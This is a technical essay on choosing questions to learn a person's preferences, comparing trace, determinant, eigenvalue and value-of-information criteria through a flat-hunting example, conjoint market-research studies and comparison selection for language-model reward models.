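If the agent may ask about any direction of length one, minimising the trace, the determinant or the largest eigenvalue of the posterior covariance leads to the same next question, but the three criteria can lead to different questions when the agent must choose from a fixed list. None of them depends on what the agent will use its knowledge for, and sometimes that use matters more than which of the three it minimises.

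### One list, different best questions

Suppose the flat-hunter's weights on light and quiet are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1, and σ² = 1. The agent can ask about a flat that is one step brighter, u = (1, 0), or one that is three steps quieter, u = (0, 3).

| Question | Variance of light | Variance of quiet | Trace | Determinant | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
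| One step brighter | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Three steps quieter | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

The question about light lowers the trace by 3.2, compared with 0.9 for the question about quiet. The question about quiet lowers the determinant more, because it divides the variance of its weight by ten instead of five. It also provides more information, 1.66 bits against 1.16, so an agent that maximises information gain starts with the weight it already knows better. If there is time for a second question, this agent and one that minimises the trace each ask the question they skipped, and both end with the same covariance matrix. The choice of criterion therefore matters here only if the interview stops after one question.

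Minimising the largest eigenvalue selects the same question as minimising the trace in this example, but it doesn't always. If the variances were 4 and 3.5, the trace would be 4.30 after the question about light and 4.11 after the one about quiet, so minimising the trace would select quiet. The largest eigenvalue would be 3.5 after the question about light and 4 after the one about quiet, so minimising it would select light. When two directions tie as the least known, no single question lowers the largest eigenvalue, so a greedy agent that minimises it can't distinguish a useful first question from a useless one.

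Chaloner and Verdinelli describe a family of criteria, proposed by Kiefer in 1975, that contains all three. The agent raises each eigenvalue of Σ′ to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1, the criterion is the trace divided by the number of weights. As p approaches zero, it becomes equivalent to the determinant, and as p grows without limit, it approaches the largest eigenvalue. A larger p gives more importance to the directions the agent knows least. The ranking of the two questions in the table reverses at p ≈ 0.2.

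### Changing the units of a feature

Suppose the agent measures quiet in steps twice as large. The weight per step doubles, its variance rises from 1 to 4, and the question about quiet becomes u = (0, 1.5). The flat-hunter hears the same question and gives the same answer. But the question now lowers the trace by 3.6, more than the question about light, which still lowers it by 3.2. The information gain remains 1.66 bits, because it depends only on how uncertain the agent is about her reply and how noisy the reply is.

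In general, recoding the features multiplies the determinant of every possible posterior covariance by the same constant, so the ranking of the questions by determinant stays the same. SAS's *The OPTEX Procedure*, the manual for a program that searches for optimal designs, warns that the coding affects A-optimal designs but not D-optimal ones. It gives this and the extra work of updating the trace during a search as reasons why A-optimality is less common.

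The determinant loses this advantage if the rule for allowed questions depends on the units. In the example, the question about light was the best question of length one before the change of units. After the change, light and quiet both have variance 4, so every question of length one is equally informative.

Anyone who uses the trace therefore has to decide how serious an error in one weight is compared with an error in another. Stating every weight in euros isn't enough, because the weights are in euros per step and somebody has to choose the steps. If flats typically differ by half a step in light and by three steps in quiet, an error of €10 per step distorts a comparison by €5 for light and €30 for quiet. Standardising the features, the remedy mentioned earlier, sets each step by how much flats on the market vary in that feature.

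### Putting weights on the errors

The agent can specify which errors matter by minimising the weighted trace tr(WΣ′), where W is the matrix called A earlier. A question lowers this trace by uᵀΣWΣu / (σ² + uᵀΣu).

Suppose the flat-hunter's weights on light and quiet again have variances of 4 and 1, and she will have to choose between two equally bright flats, one a step quieter than the other. Only her weight on quiet affects this choice, so W has a 1 in the entry for quiet and zeros elsewhere. The agent can ask about one step of light or one step of quiet. An agent that minimises the plain trace asks about light, because that lowers the trace by 3.2, while asking about quiet would lower it by only 0.5. But asking about light leaves the variance of her weight on quiet at 1, and asking about quiet would have halved it.

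Correlations can make this mistake much less harmful. With the flat-hunter's original prior, whose rows are (3, 2) and (2, 3), minimising the plain trace selects the question about overall comfort, which lowers the variance of her weight on quiet from 3 to 0.92. The best question of length one for reducing that variance, (0.24, 0.97), lowers it to 0.67. So the agent gets 89% of the possible reduction without knowing what the choice will be.

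Toubia and Hauser (2007), in *On Managerially Efficient Experimental Designs*, apply this kind of weighting to market research. In one example, a manufacturer will add a feature to a device only if customers value it more than a price cut of $16.50. The decision depends on the feature's weight minus a third of the weight on a $50 price cut. A standard survey design estimates the individual weights as precisely as possible, but the variance of such differences is 11% higher than that of the weights. A design aimed at the differences removes this excess, but it uses less extreme prices, which makes the estimate of the price weight worse.

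Across 1,000 randomly generated sets of decisions, designs aimed at the decisions had about 9% less error than the standard design. When some decisions mattered more than others, the improvement averaged 14%, or 9% if the designer wrongly treated them as equally important. So identifying the relevant quantities helped more than weighting them exactly. In a third example, about a restaurant chain, the improvement was 30%, though relative to a D-optimal design. These surveys were fixed in advance. Toubia and Hauser value a 10% gain in efficiency at $13,500, assuming 300 respondents at about $450 each.

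### The value of a question in euros

The weighted trace still counts squared errors, including errors that wouldn't change what the agent recommends. Expected value of information (EVOI) counts only improvements in the recommendation. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* defines it as

EVOI = E[ max over x of x·m′ ] − max over x of x·m,

where x runs over the available options and the expectation averages over the person's possible answers. The second term is the expected utility of the best recommendation now, and the first is the same thing after the question.

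When there are two options, this has a simple formula. Let μ be the agent's estimate of how much better the first flat is than the second, after allowing for rent, and let c be the difference between their features. A numerical answer will move the estimate by a Gaussian amount with variance s² = (cᵀΣu)²/(σ² + uᵀΣu), which is the fall in the weighted trace for W = ccᵀ. Then

EVOI = s φ(μ/s) − |μ| Φ(−|μ|/s),

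where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the probability below a point, as before.

Suppose the flat-hunter, with her original prior, has shortlisted two flats at the same rent. The first is one step brighter and one step noisier than the second, so c = (1, −1) and μ = 0.

| Question | Fall in trace | Information gain | Fall in weighted trace | EVOI per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
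| Comfort overall | 4.17 | 1.29 bits | 0 | €0 |
| Light alone | 3.25 | 1.00 bits | 0.25 | €2 |
| Light against quiet | 0.50 | 0.50 bits | 1 | €4 |

The ranking is reversed. The question about overall comfort is the best by both the trace and information gain, but it doesn't help with this choice.

If the first flat cost €30 a month more, the question about light against quiet would still lower the weighted trace by 1. But its EVOI would be less than half a cent, because the answer would almost never change the recommendation. The agent can therefore also use EVOI to decide when to stop. It can end the interview once no question is worth the trouble of answering, provided later questions couldn't add anything either.

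That proviso matters when answers are comparisons. Suppose the agent estimates that the first flat is ahead by €10, and the only question available is a balanced comparison of light against quiet. Either answer changes the lead by €8, so the agent recommends the same flat whatever she says, and the question has an EVOI of zero. But if her first answer went against that flat, a second such answer would lower the lead by about another €6 and reverse the recommendation. An agent that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first question, whereas one that minimises the trace would keep asking, because every comparison removes some variance.

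### What it costs to compute

*The Last Expectation* (2026) divides calculating the value of information into three computations: finding the expected result of each action after a given answer, picking the best action, and averaging over all possible answers. The agent has to repeat these for every candidate question. For a catalogue of N items, m samples from the agent's beliefs and questions that show k items, *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* gives the time for one question as on the order of Nmk². With 1,682 films, 943 samples and 1.4 million possible pairs, that is roughly nine trillion operations, and the exhaustive search took more than a day.

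The paper's alternative treats the items in a question as points that can move freely in the space of features. It improves the points by gradient ascent, then replaces each with the real item that the agent would recommend if the person chose that point. One version took about a second for the film catalogue and about as long for a million books and 500 samples. A greedy method that adds one item at a time took 0.01 seconds for the films but over four seconds for the books.

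The last step works because of a theorem by Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier. If people make no mistakes, replacing the items in a question with the items that the agent would recommend after each answer never lowers the EVOI. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) uses a related shortcut for pairs. The agent picks the two options for which the expected utility of the better one,

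E[ max(x₁·θ, x₂·θ) ],

is largest. With error-free answers, a pair that maximises this also maximises the value of the question, and there is no inner search for the best recommendation. For a Gaussian belief it has a closed formula that takes about d² operations per pair, as the trace does. *qEUBO* (2023) extends the method to questions with more than two options and to logistic noise. In its tests, with two or four options per question, the method beat every competitor on every problem.

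So computing time is no longer a strong argument against choosing questions for their value to the decision. A more lasting weakness of this approach is that it looks only one question ahead. When simulated users answered questions about the film catalogue, the exhaustive search for the highest EVOI gave the best recommendations of the main methods after two questions, but then fell behind. It needed six questions to cut the loss in utility to about a tenth of its initial value, while a rule that compared the favourite films of two users drawn from the agent's beliefs needed five. These tests didn't include an agent that minimised the trace.

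### Do questions aimed at the decision help?

Some errors in θ never affect a choice. If all flats cost the same, doubling every weight leaves the ranking of the flats unchanged, yet the trace still includes all the uncertainty about the overall size of the weights. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) choose questions that distinguish only between preferences that lead to different behaviour, such as different rankings. Their method did better than choosing questions by information gain about all the weights in a synthetic task, an assistive robotics task and a language task with real data.

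The size of the benefit depends on how much is at stake in the decision. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) considers the choice between two drugs for Parkinson's disease, where one may improve tremor but worsen cognition. Its agent shows a clinician pairs of outcomes, each described by 13 scores, and asks which is better. It chooses the pairs to learn how often the outcome under one drug would be preferred to the outcome under the other, for patients like those it will advise on. The comparison agent chooses pairs by their information gain about the whole preference model.

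After 80 comparisons, the targeted agent's squared error was about a quarter of the rival's when the drugs differed mildly, and a fourteenth when they differed strongly. When the drugs had nearly the same effects, the two agents did equally well. The clinician was simulated, and their preferences were a weighted sum of the scores, so the results show how much targeting can help when the model of the answers is roughly right.

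### When only the sign matters

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that standard design criteria waste questions when the aim is to predict which of two options a person prefers. The agent then needs only the sign of u·θ for each pair. With D-optimality and related criteria, it chooses questions to reduce its uncertainty everywhere, even where the sign is already clear.

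Suppose the agent estimates that one flat is worth €80 more than another, give or take €50, and that a third is worth €5 more than a fourth, give or take €10. The first estimate is less precise, but its sign is settled. The second could go either way. Zhao and Jun propose a greedy rule that scores each pair by

the half-width of the confidence interval − the size of the estimated difference.

The first pair scores −30 and the second scores 5, so the agent asks about the second.

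The greedy rule can provably need far fewer answers than a rule that always asks about the least certain weight. In one example with d features, each question asks about one feature, and the true weights are all 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. The number of answers needed to settle a weight's sign is proportional to one over the square of that weight. The least-certain rule spreads its questions almost evenly, so every weight gets about as many as the last one needs. It needs on the order of d/ε² answers, while the greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε², ignoring logarithms. With ten features and ε = 0.1, the ratio is 1,000 to 109 (9 for the weights of 1 and 100 for the last).

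The rule in this comparison is related to G-optimality, which minimises the largest variance of any prediction. Zhao and Jun don't analyse the trace, but the result also applies to it. Another question about a weight reduces the trace by an amount that depends on how many questions about that weight have already been answered, and hardly at all on the weight's sign. An agent that minimises the trace would therefore also spread its questions almost evenly.

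A second algorithm comes with a more general guarantee. It chooses a mix of questions to make the largest value of

(variance of the estimate of u·θ) / (u·θ)²

as small as possible over all pairs. Since the agent doesn't know u·θ, the algorithm works in rounds and drops each pair once its sign looks clear. The main term in the number of answers it needs is within a constant factor of the minimum for any method that gets every sign right with high probability, though the constant is larger when some preferences are very strong. The guarantee has a price. It relies on a confidence bound that holds only if the questions don't depend on earlier answers, so the algorithm finishes by asking its whole list again.

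Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's public data set of human judgements about AI responses. They kept a small language model fixed and learned only a vector of weights on its internal features, so the problem was the linear one described here. Over 50 runs, the rule predicted held-out judgements more accurately than five other methods. D-optimal design did well early but improved little later. Using the closest pair for every question gave slow improvement at first but caught up. When the learned weights were used to pick the best of eight responses, the greedy rule again did best on average, but its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals in these comparisons included zero.

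In simulated data, 40 of 100 pairs were nearly tied, and these 40 all shared one unknown direction. The method that asked about the closest pair kept returning to them and learned too little about the other 60. The second algorithm settled the most signs at both budgets, 10,048 and 20,000 answers. Some advantage was to be expected, because the test for a settled sign closely resembles the quantity the algorithm is designed to improve.

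The drawback of counting correct signs is that it treats all mistakes alike. Two nearly tied flats are the hardest to rank, but confusing them does the least harm. In the example with ten features, the greedy rule uses 100 of its 109 answers on the weight that matters least to her. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model, which scores an AI's responses, should rank all of them finely and not just find the best. That is a good reason for some uses of a reward model, but someone looking for a flat would prefer to save the €4 a month.

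### Choices the agent can't foresee

All these alternatives require information about the decision. EVOI needs the list of options, the weighted trace needs W, and Zhao and Jun's methods need the pairs whose signs matter. An agent that learns a person's tastes now and will advise her for years may have none of these.

Such an agent has a decision-based reason to minimise the plain trace. When the features are standardised and uncorrelated, the trace equals the average squared error in the predicted utilities, so the agent doesn't need to know which flats will come up.

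The argument also works for money lost through bad choices. Suppose the flat-hunter will one day choose between two flats, and the difference in rent is equally likely to be anything from −L to L, where L is large. The agent will recommend the flat with the higher estimated value. For a given difference in features c, let v = cᵀΣ′c be the variance that remains. Her expected loss, compared with choosing on her true preferences, is the two-option formula for EVOI with s² = v. The area under that formula, as μ runs over all values, is v/2, so the average loss is v/(4L). Averaged over random pairs of flats with standardised features, it is

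tr Σ′ / (2L).

With rents that differ by up to €500, the flat-hunter loses €0.60 a month on average if the agent asks nothing, and €0.18 after the question about comfort overall. The amounts are small because most of these choices are obvious. That question was useless for choosing between two flats at the same rent that trade light against quiet, but it is the best question of length one when the agent can't foresee the choice. This result depends on the rents varying widely and on there being only two flats. To protect her against the least favourable c instead of an average one, the agent would minimise the largest eigenvalue.

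Choosing questions for one decision can also leave the agent badly prepared for another. In Zhao and Jun's example, nine of the ten weights have had only one answer each after 109 answers. Spreading those answers evenly would have left about a tenth as much total variance, though the sign of the smallest weight would still have been in doubt. Giordani and colleagues warn that, similarly, a medical agent that concentrates on typical patients may learn less about the preferences that matter for rare patients.

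## How well does this work with real people and AI reward models?

Chamon and Ribeiro came closest to testing the plain trace on real preferences. In their film survey, they replayed ratings that people had already given and compared the trace only with random selection. Researchers who questioned people live, or used the questions to train reward models, have mostly optimised criteria related to the trace. Their methods usually beat the baselines, but the gains are modest with real people and larger in simulations where the answers follow the agent's own model.

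### Adaptive surveys in market research

Market researchers use conjoint surveys to learn people's preferences. In a typical survey, a respondent answers about a dozen questions, picking one of several product profiles each time. Toubia and colleagues designed their polyhedral method for ratings of paired products. It tracks the set of weights that fit a person's answers.

*Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, published in 2004, extended this to plain choices. The agent looks for options that seem equally attractive and whose dividing plane cuts across the longest axis of the set. This limits the largest uncertainty about any combination of weights, so it resembles E-optimality. If the set were an ellipsoid and every direction were available, minimising the trace would lead to the same question. In a survey about executive education, 354 people chose among four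 programmes at a time. The survey showed that the method was practical and how fast the set shrank, but it did not show whether the weights predicted anyone's choices.

In this version, one wrong answer permanently excludes the true weights from the set. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) therefore assumes that people pick their true favourite with a fixed probability and otherwise pick one of the other options at random. It also reports the first test of whether choice-based polyhedral questions predict what people choose.

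The respondents were 2,255 keen wine drinkers in Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Each wine had five features with four levels each: closure (such as cork or screw cap), type, origin, size of winery and price. Everyone answered two sets of ten questions, each set designed by a different method. Later they ranked six cases of wine, knowing that one person in 200 would win a case worth $100. For legal reasons, the Australians ranked hypothetical prizes instead. The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

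| Adaptive method and its baseline | Australia and New Zealand | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Polyhedral, against a standard balanced design | 0.468 against 0.430 | not compared |
| Polyhedral with errors, against a design customised to the average person | 0.483 against 0.449 | 0.300 against 0.293 |

The baselines were strong. Each was the best set of ten questions, by D-optimality, from a larger fixed design, and the customised one also used a pretest with 66 people. The adaptive questions did better in both comparisons, the first with 527 respondents and the second with 1,728, but the evidence is only suggestive, with p-values just under 0.07 and 0.06. In one of the two American panels, the customised design did slightly better.

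How the researchers turned answers into weights mattered more than how they chose the questions. Hierarchical Bayes estimates everyone's weights together, so each person's estimate also uses other people's answers. It raised the average correlation to 0.411, from 0.350 with the polyhedral method's own estimate. That improvement of 0.06 is larger than any in the table. Still, the choice of questions could affect a business decision. With a $10 discount, the customised questions implied that screw-cap wines would win 44.3% of the premium market, while the adaptive ones implied 39.8%.

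Simulations in the same paper suggest that adapting the questions helps most when tastes vary widely and people answer reliably. In that case, after eight questions and with hierarchical Bayes as the estimator, the error in the weights was 0.448 for the best adaptive method and 0.562 for the standard design. When tastes were similar and answers noisy, the errors were 0.595 and 0.604.

*Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires* combines experimental design with regularisation, which keeps the estimate from following individual answers too closely. In simulations and an online experiment with 500 participants, its questionnaires outperformed existing ones in most cases. The method selects questions using a version of the polyhedral rules, so these results don't test minimising the trace either.

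### The ellipsoidal method

*Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, by Sauré and Vielma, replaces the polyhedron with a Gaussian belief and updates it by moment matching. It chooses questions greedily using D-optimality, minimising the expected n-th root of the determinant of the posterior covariance for n weights.

This quantity provably depends on the question through only two numbers, the expected difference in utility between the options (u·m) and the variance in the question's direction (uᵀΣu). A standard optimisation program can therefore search all possible pairs of products, and the search took about a quarter of a second per question. Minimising the trace would also require uᵀΣ²u, which makes the search harder but doesn't make any one pair harder to score.

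Sauré and Vielma tested the method in four settings, each with 100 simulated people who had 12 preference weights each. The table shows results for the setting with noisy answers and widely varying tastes. All four rows use the same Bayesian estimator, so the differences in results come only from the questions.

| Questions chosen by | Error in weights after 8 | Error in weights after 16 | Choices predicted after 16 |
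|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal method | 0.98 | 0.76 | 82% |
| Polyhedral method | 1.12 | 0.97 | 76% |
| Polyhedral method with errors | 1.09 | 0.94 | 77% |
| Robust method | 1.15 | 1.02 | 75% |

Eight ellipsoidal questions were about as useful as sixteen polyhedral ones. The error is a root-mean-square error in the rescaled weights, so a method that minimises the determinant also did well on a measure close to the trace. But the advantage took time to appear. When answers were more reliable and tastes varied widely, all four errors were between 0.89 and 0.91 after four questions.

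These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the simulated people had tastes drawn from the agent's own prior and made errors of the kind it assumed. Sauré and Vielma also tried a prior centred away from the true population average, and report that the method still did better than the alternatives. But their tests used no real people and compared the method only with other adaptive methods, so the results don't show how much it would gain over a good fixed questionnaire.

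### Choosing comparisons for a language model's reward model

Developers train reward models to predict which responses people prefer, then use the scores to train a language model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a common design. A language model turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, or features, and the score is a weighted sum of them. The score has the same form as the flat-hunter's utility, but with 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B or 8,192 for LLaMA 70B instead of two.

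Mukherjee and colleagues developed an early method called Dope, short for D-optimal preference elicitation. Its questions are lists of responses, which people either rate item by item or rank. A ranking counts as a comparison of every pair on the list, so a list of four contributes six difference vectors. Before anyone answers, Dope calculates the proportions in which to show the lists that maximise the determinant of the information matrix. It then draws lists at random in those proportions, so it is an approximate design that doesn't adapt to answers. Mukherjee and colleagues evaluated it on existing question-answering problems.

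Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the answers so far to choose the next comparisons. As in the Laplace approximation, a comparison with difference vector z adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the information matrix, where p is the current model's predicted probability that the first response wins. They choose comparisons that maximise the determinant of the information matrix, which is again D-optimality. A second version also includes information from earlier rounds in the matrix.

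The researchers compared eight selection methods on two of Anthropic's public data sets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, a method picked between 125 and 1,000 comparisons from about 20,000 candidates, and the researchers then retrained the reward model. They repeated every run with five random seeds. The two D-optimal versions ranked responses more accurately than the other six methods, were better at picking the best of 500, and were more stable from run to run. One of the other six maximised the determinant without the factor p(1 − p), much as Mukherjee and colleagues do, so taking the predicted answer into account seems to help.

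To keep costs down, Shen and colleagues used existing "golden" reward models instead of people to judge all of these comparisons. Fatigue and changes of mind don't affect a golden model's judgements, and it can compare replies to different prompts. Such cross-prompt comparisons made every method more efficient, but a person may find it hard to say whether a recipe is better than an apology. D-optimal design was less successful in Zhao and Jun's test, which used human judgements.

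Shen and colleagues prefer the determinant to the trace because the trace requires inverting the information matrix. This argument is weak for their own algorithm, which scores each candidate by how fast the criterion changes with the weight on that candidate. If M is the information matrix of the whole pool, the scores are proportional to

determinant: p(1 − p) zᵀM⁻¹z

trace: p(1 − p) zᵀM⁻²z

Both the trace and the determinant criteria use the inverse, and one inversion per round is enough to score all the candidate questions. A better argument for the determinant is that the trace depends on the units of the features. Retraining can scale one learned feature up and another down without changing any prediction, so anyone who uses the trace here needs a weighting matrix.

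### Personalising an image generator

Of the studies on reward models and generators described here, *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to minimising the trace itself. It minimises tr(V·I⁻¹), where I is the information matrix and V is a weighting matrix built from differences between pairs of words that could appear in a prompt, such as two styles or two kinds of lighting. The method therefore aims to reduce errors in predicted preferences rather than errors in individual weights.

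The task is to learn which images a user likes. A prompt grows in six steps, from a subject to details such as lighting. At each step the user picks one of four images made by the generator Stable Diffusion, so one episode gives six choices. The features are 768 numbers that describe the prompt. Before the first episode the method calculates how often to use each word, which takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The user's tastes are still unknown at that point, so the method treats all four images as equally likely to be picked.

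Schacht and colleagues also prove a bound that links the criterion to squared error when answers are choices. The matrix of expected squared errors is at most (1 − r)⁻⁴ times I⁻¹, where r < 1 limits how far the estimate can be from the truth. The bound is loose, since the constant (1 − r)⁻⁴ is 16 when r = ½.

In the main experiment, the language model GPT-4.1-mini acted as the user, picking the image that best matched a style description it was given. After 50 episodes, or 300 choices, the weights learned from designed prompts predicted 60.4% of new choices, compared with 51.1% for random prompts and 25% for guessing. With fewer episodes, accuracy stayed near 60% for designed prompts but was lower for random ones.

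The results varied widely between styles. The designed prompts were ahead by 28 percentage points for cyberpunk and by 23 for ancient, but behind by 23 for forest, 11 for landscape and 4 for noir. The average advantage across the ten styles was 9.4 points, and the variation between styles gives it a standard error of about 5 points, so it may partly reflect which styles were chosen. The human results are preliminary. They show images for one participant, who liked forests, and include no measure of accuracy.

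### When people are noisier than the agent thinks

In the linear-Gaussian model, the posterior covariance doesn't depend on what the person answers, so the trace falls as predicted even if the model is badly wrong. Suppose the agent asks the flat-hunter about comfort overall, where the prior variance is 5. It assumes an answer noise of 1 (a typical error of €10), but the true noise is 9 (a typical error of €30). After one answer, the agent reports a variance of 5/6, or about 0.83.

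To find the true error, let P be the prior variance, σ² the assumed noise and τ² the true noise. The agent moves its estimate towards her answer by the fraction K = P/(P + σ²), here five sixths. The expected squared error is then

(1 − K)²P + K²τ² = 0.14 + 6.25 = 6.39.

If the agent had asked nothing, the error would have been 5. The question made the estimate worse, but the agent believes it removed five sixths of the uncertainty. In general, one answer makes the estimate worse if τ² is greater than P + 2σ², which is 7 here.

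| Answers | Variance the agent reports | True squared error | Error if it knew the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 6.39 | 3.21 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 3.76 | 2.37 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 1.67 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

After ten answers the estimate is nearly as good as it could be, but the reported variance is still only about a ninth of what it should be. An agent that stops once the trace is low enough would stop far too early.

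Assuming the wrong noise level also leads to the wrong questions. With an assumed noise of 1, the agent switches to the trade-off between light and quiet after one question about comfort overall. With the correct noise of 9, it would ask about comfort overall eight times first. After four questions split evenly between the two directions, the agent calculates a trace of 0.79, but the true error is 5.87, hardly below the initial 6. Analysing the same four answers with the correct noise reduces the error to 3.19, and asking all four questions about comfort overall would have reduced it to 2.55. Most of the extra error therefore comes from giving the answers too much weight, and a later analysis can remove that part.

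A ninefold mistake is plausible when the answers come from many people, as they do for most reward models. If the annotators' own errors have variance 1 and their tastes in comfort have variance 8, a single answer from a random annotator varies around the average taste with variance 9.

Individuals are inconsistent too. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people's choices between gambles are consistent only about 75% to 85% of the time. If two answers to the same question agree that often, and errors are independent and equally common on every question, 8% to 15% of answers go against the person's usual preference. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people decided which of two patients should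 get a kidney. For some of the repeated pairs, a similar share of answers, 10% to 18%, differed from the participant's own majority choice. Under the probit model, the two patients in such a pair differ in utility by only about 0.9 to 1.3 standard deviations of the noise.

Comparison questions don't solve the problem, since in the probit and logistic models they can't raise the trace above its starting value either. If a woman picks the bright flat five times and the quiet one five times, the agent becomes confident that she values the two about equally, rather than concluding that its model is wrong.

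### Unstable tastes and the wrong kind of model

Keswani and colleagues simulated people whose moral preferences break the usual assumptions. They compared random pairs with two other ways of choosing pairs: maximising information gain, and asking about the pair closest to the current boundary between predicted answers. They used 50 simulated people for each setting, with 3 to 15 features and up to 50 comparisons, and measured how often the learned weights correctly predicted choices in 1,000 new pairs. Neither method minimised the trace, but both use earlier answers to choose later questions, and this caused problems.

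In one set of simulations, the simulated people changed their preferences once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some dropped all but their most important feature, some went from one feature to many, and others adopted entirely new weights. With five features, information gain usually recovered. When people kept only their top feature after ten comparisons, information gain overtook random questions within another ten. With ten features and a later change, both methods often only matched random questions or did worse. The kidney experiment suggests that real people's preferences also change, since many participants' weights shifted from one daily session to the next.

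Recovery is slow in the Gaussian model because the model gives every answer equal weight. Suppose comfort overall is worth €60 a step to the flat-hunter for the first ten answers and €20 for the next ten. The estimate ends up near €40, with a reported standard deviation of about €2. An agent can allow for drift by adding a little variance after each question, as engineers do when they track a moving object. If it adds a tenth of the noise variance each time, its estimate moves about 96% of the way from €60 to €20 over the second ten answers. However, the standard deviation then never falls much below €5, even if her tastes don't change.

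Keswani and colleagues also tested the agent with the wrong kind of model. The agent always assumed that people used a weighted sum of features, but some simulated people used if-then rules, some let one feature change the importance of another, and others used features that the agent couldn't see. The advantage of choosing questions actively shrank as the mismatch grew. When the simulated people used rules and there were few features, both active methods performed the same as random questions or worse.

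Choosing questions to minimise the trace could make this problem worse, because the method favours long questions, where a linear model is often least accurate. Suppose x extra steps of light are worth 5x − x² to the flat-hunter, in tens of euros, so each further step is worth less. If the agent always asks about two steps, she answers €60 on average, and the agent concludes that light is worth €30 a step. For flats that differ by half a step, it then predicts €15, but the true value is €22.50. More questions about two steps would lower the reported variance without correcting this error. Random questions of different lengths would at least show that the answers don't lie on a straight line.

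Keswani and colleagues found that errors in the answers were less of a problem. When they added random error to the difference in utility, as the probit model assumes, choosing questions by information gain still worked better than choosing them at random, even at high noise levels. When the weights varied from one question to the next, information gain had almost no advantage over random choice. An agent therefore needs information about the kind of inconsistency in the answers as well as the amount.

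### Making the questions more robust

As a simple precaution, the agent can assume more noise than it expects. Suppose it assumes a noise variance of 9 when the true figure is 1. After one answer about comfort overall, it reports a variance of 3.21, but the true error is only 2.19. The error would have been 0.83 if the agent had known the true noise, but the answer still improves the estimate, and overstating the error is safer than understating it. For any fixed questions and estimate of this kind, more noise means more squared error. So if the agent knows only that the noise variance is at most 9, planning for 9 gives the best worst-case result.

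The agent should take a similar precaution when it is unsure of the prior mean. If its guess at the average woman's value for comfort overall could be off by up to €20, the expected squared error before any questions could be up to 4 higher. The agent can allow for this by raising the prior variance in that direction from 5 to 9.

The method may not need a precise estimate of how often people make mistakes. In simulations, Toubia, Hauser and Garcia varied the assumed probability that a respondent picks her true favourite. Accuracy hardly changed over a wide range of values and suffered only when they assumed that people answer almost at random or almost never make mistakes.

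Other methods guard against the worst case. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) looks for recommendations with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most utility a person could lose by not getting her best option. Suppose a flat-hunter's answers imply that one flat is worth between €10 a month less and €30 a month more to her than another. She could lose up to €10 a month if the agent recommends the first flat and up to €30 if it recommends the second, so it recommends the first. The method needs no probabilities within that range, but its guarantee fails if the true value lies outside it.

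Dimitris Bertsimas and Allison O'Hair designed the robust method that Sauré and Vielma used as a baseline. It allows for a fixed fraction of the answers being wrong. It had the largest errors in the table above, even though answers in that setting were noisy. The allowance for wrong answers may not be the cause, because this method picks questions only for balance, without accounting for which directions are still uncertain.

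The agent can detect a wrong model from the answers, but not from the Gaussian covariance. In the example with a true noise of 9, the agent expects the error in its second forecast about overall comfort to have a variance of 1.83, but the actual variance is 15.4. A few errors that large should lead the agent to raise its noise estimate. To detect a wrong shape, such as a straight line where the value of light is curved, it also has to ask some questions that minimising the trace wouldn't select, as in Smith's compromise designs. The wine survey followed each set of ten designed questions with two random ones, which the researchers left out of the estimation and used to check the model's predictions.
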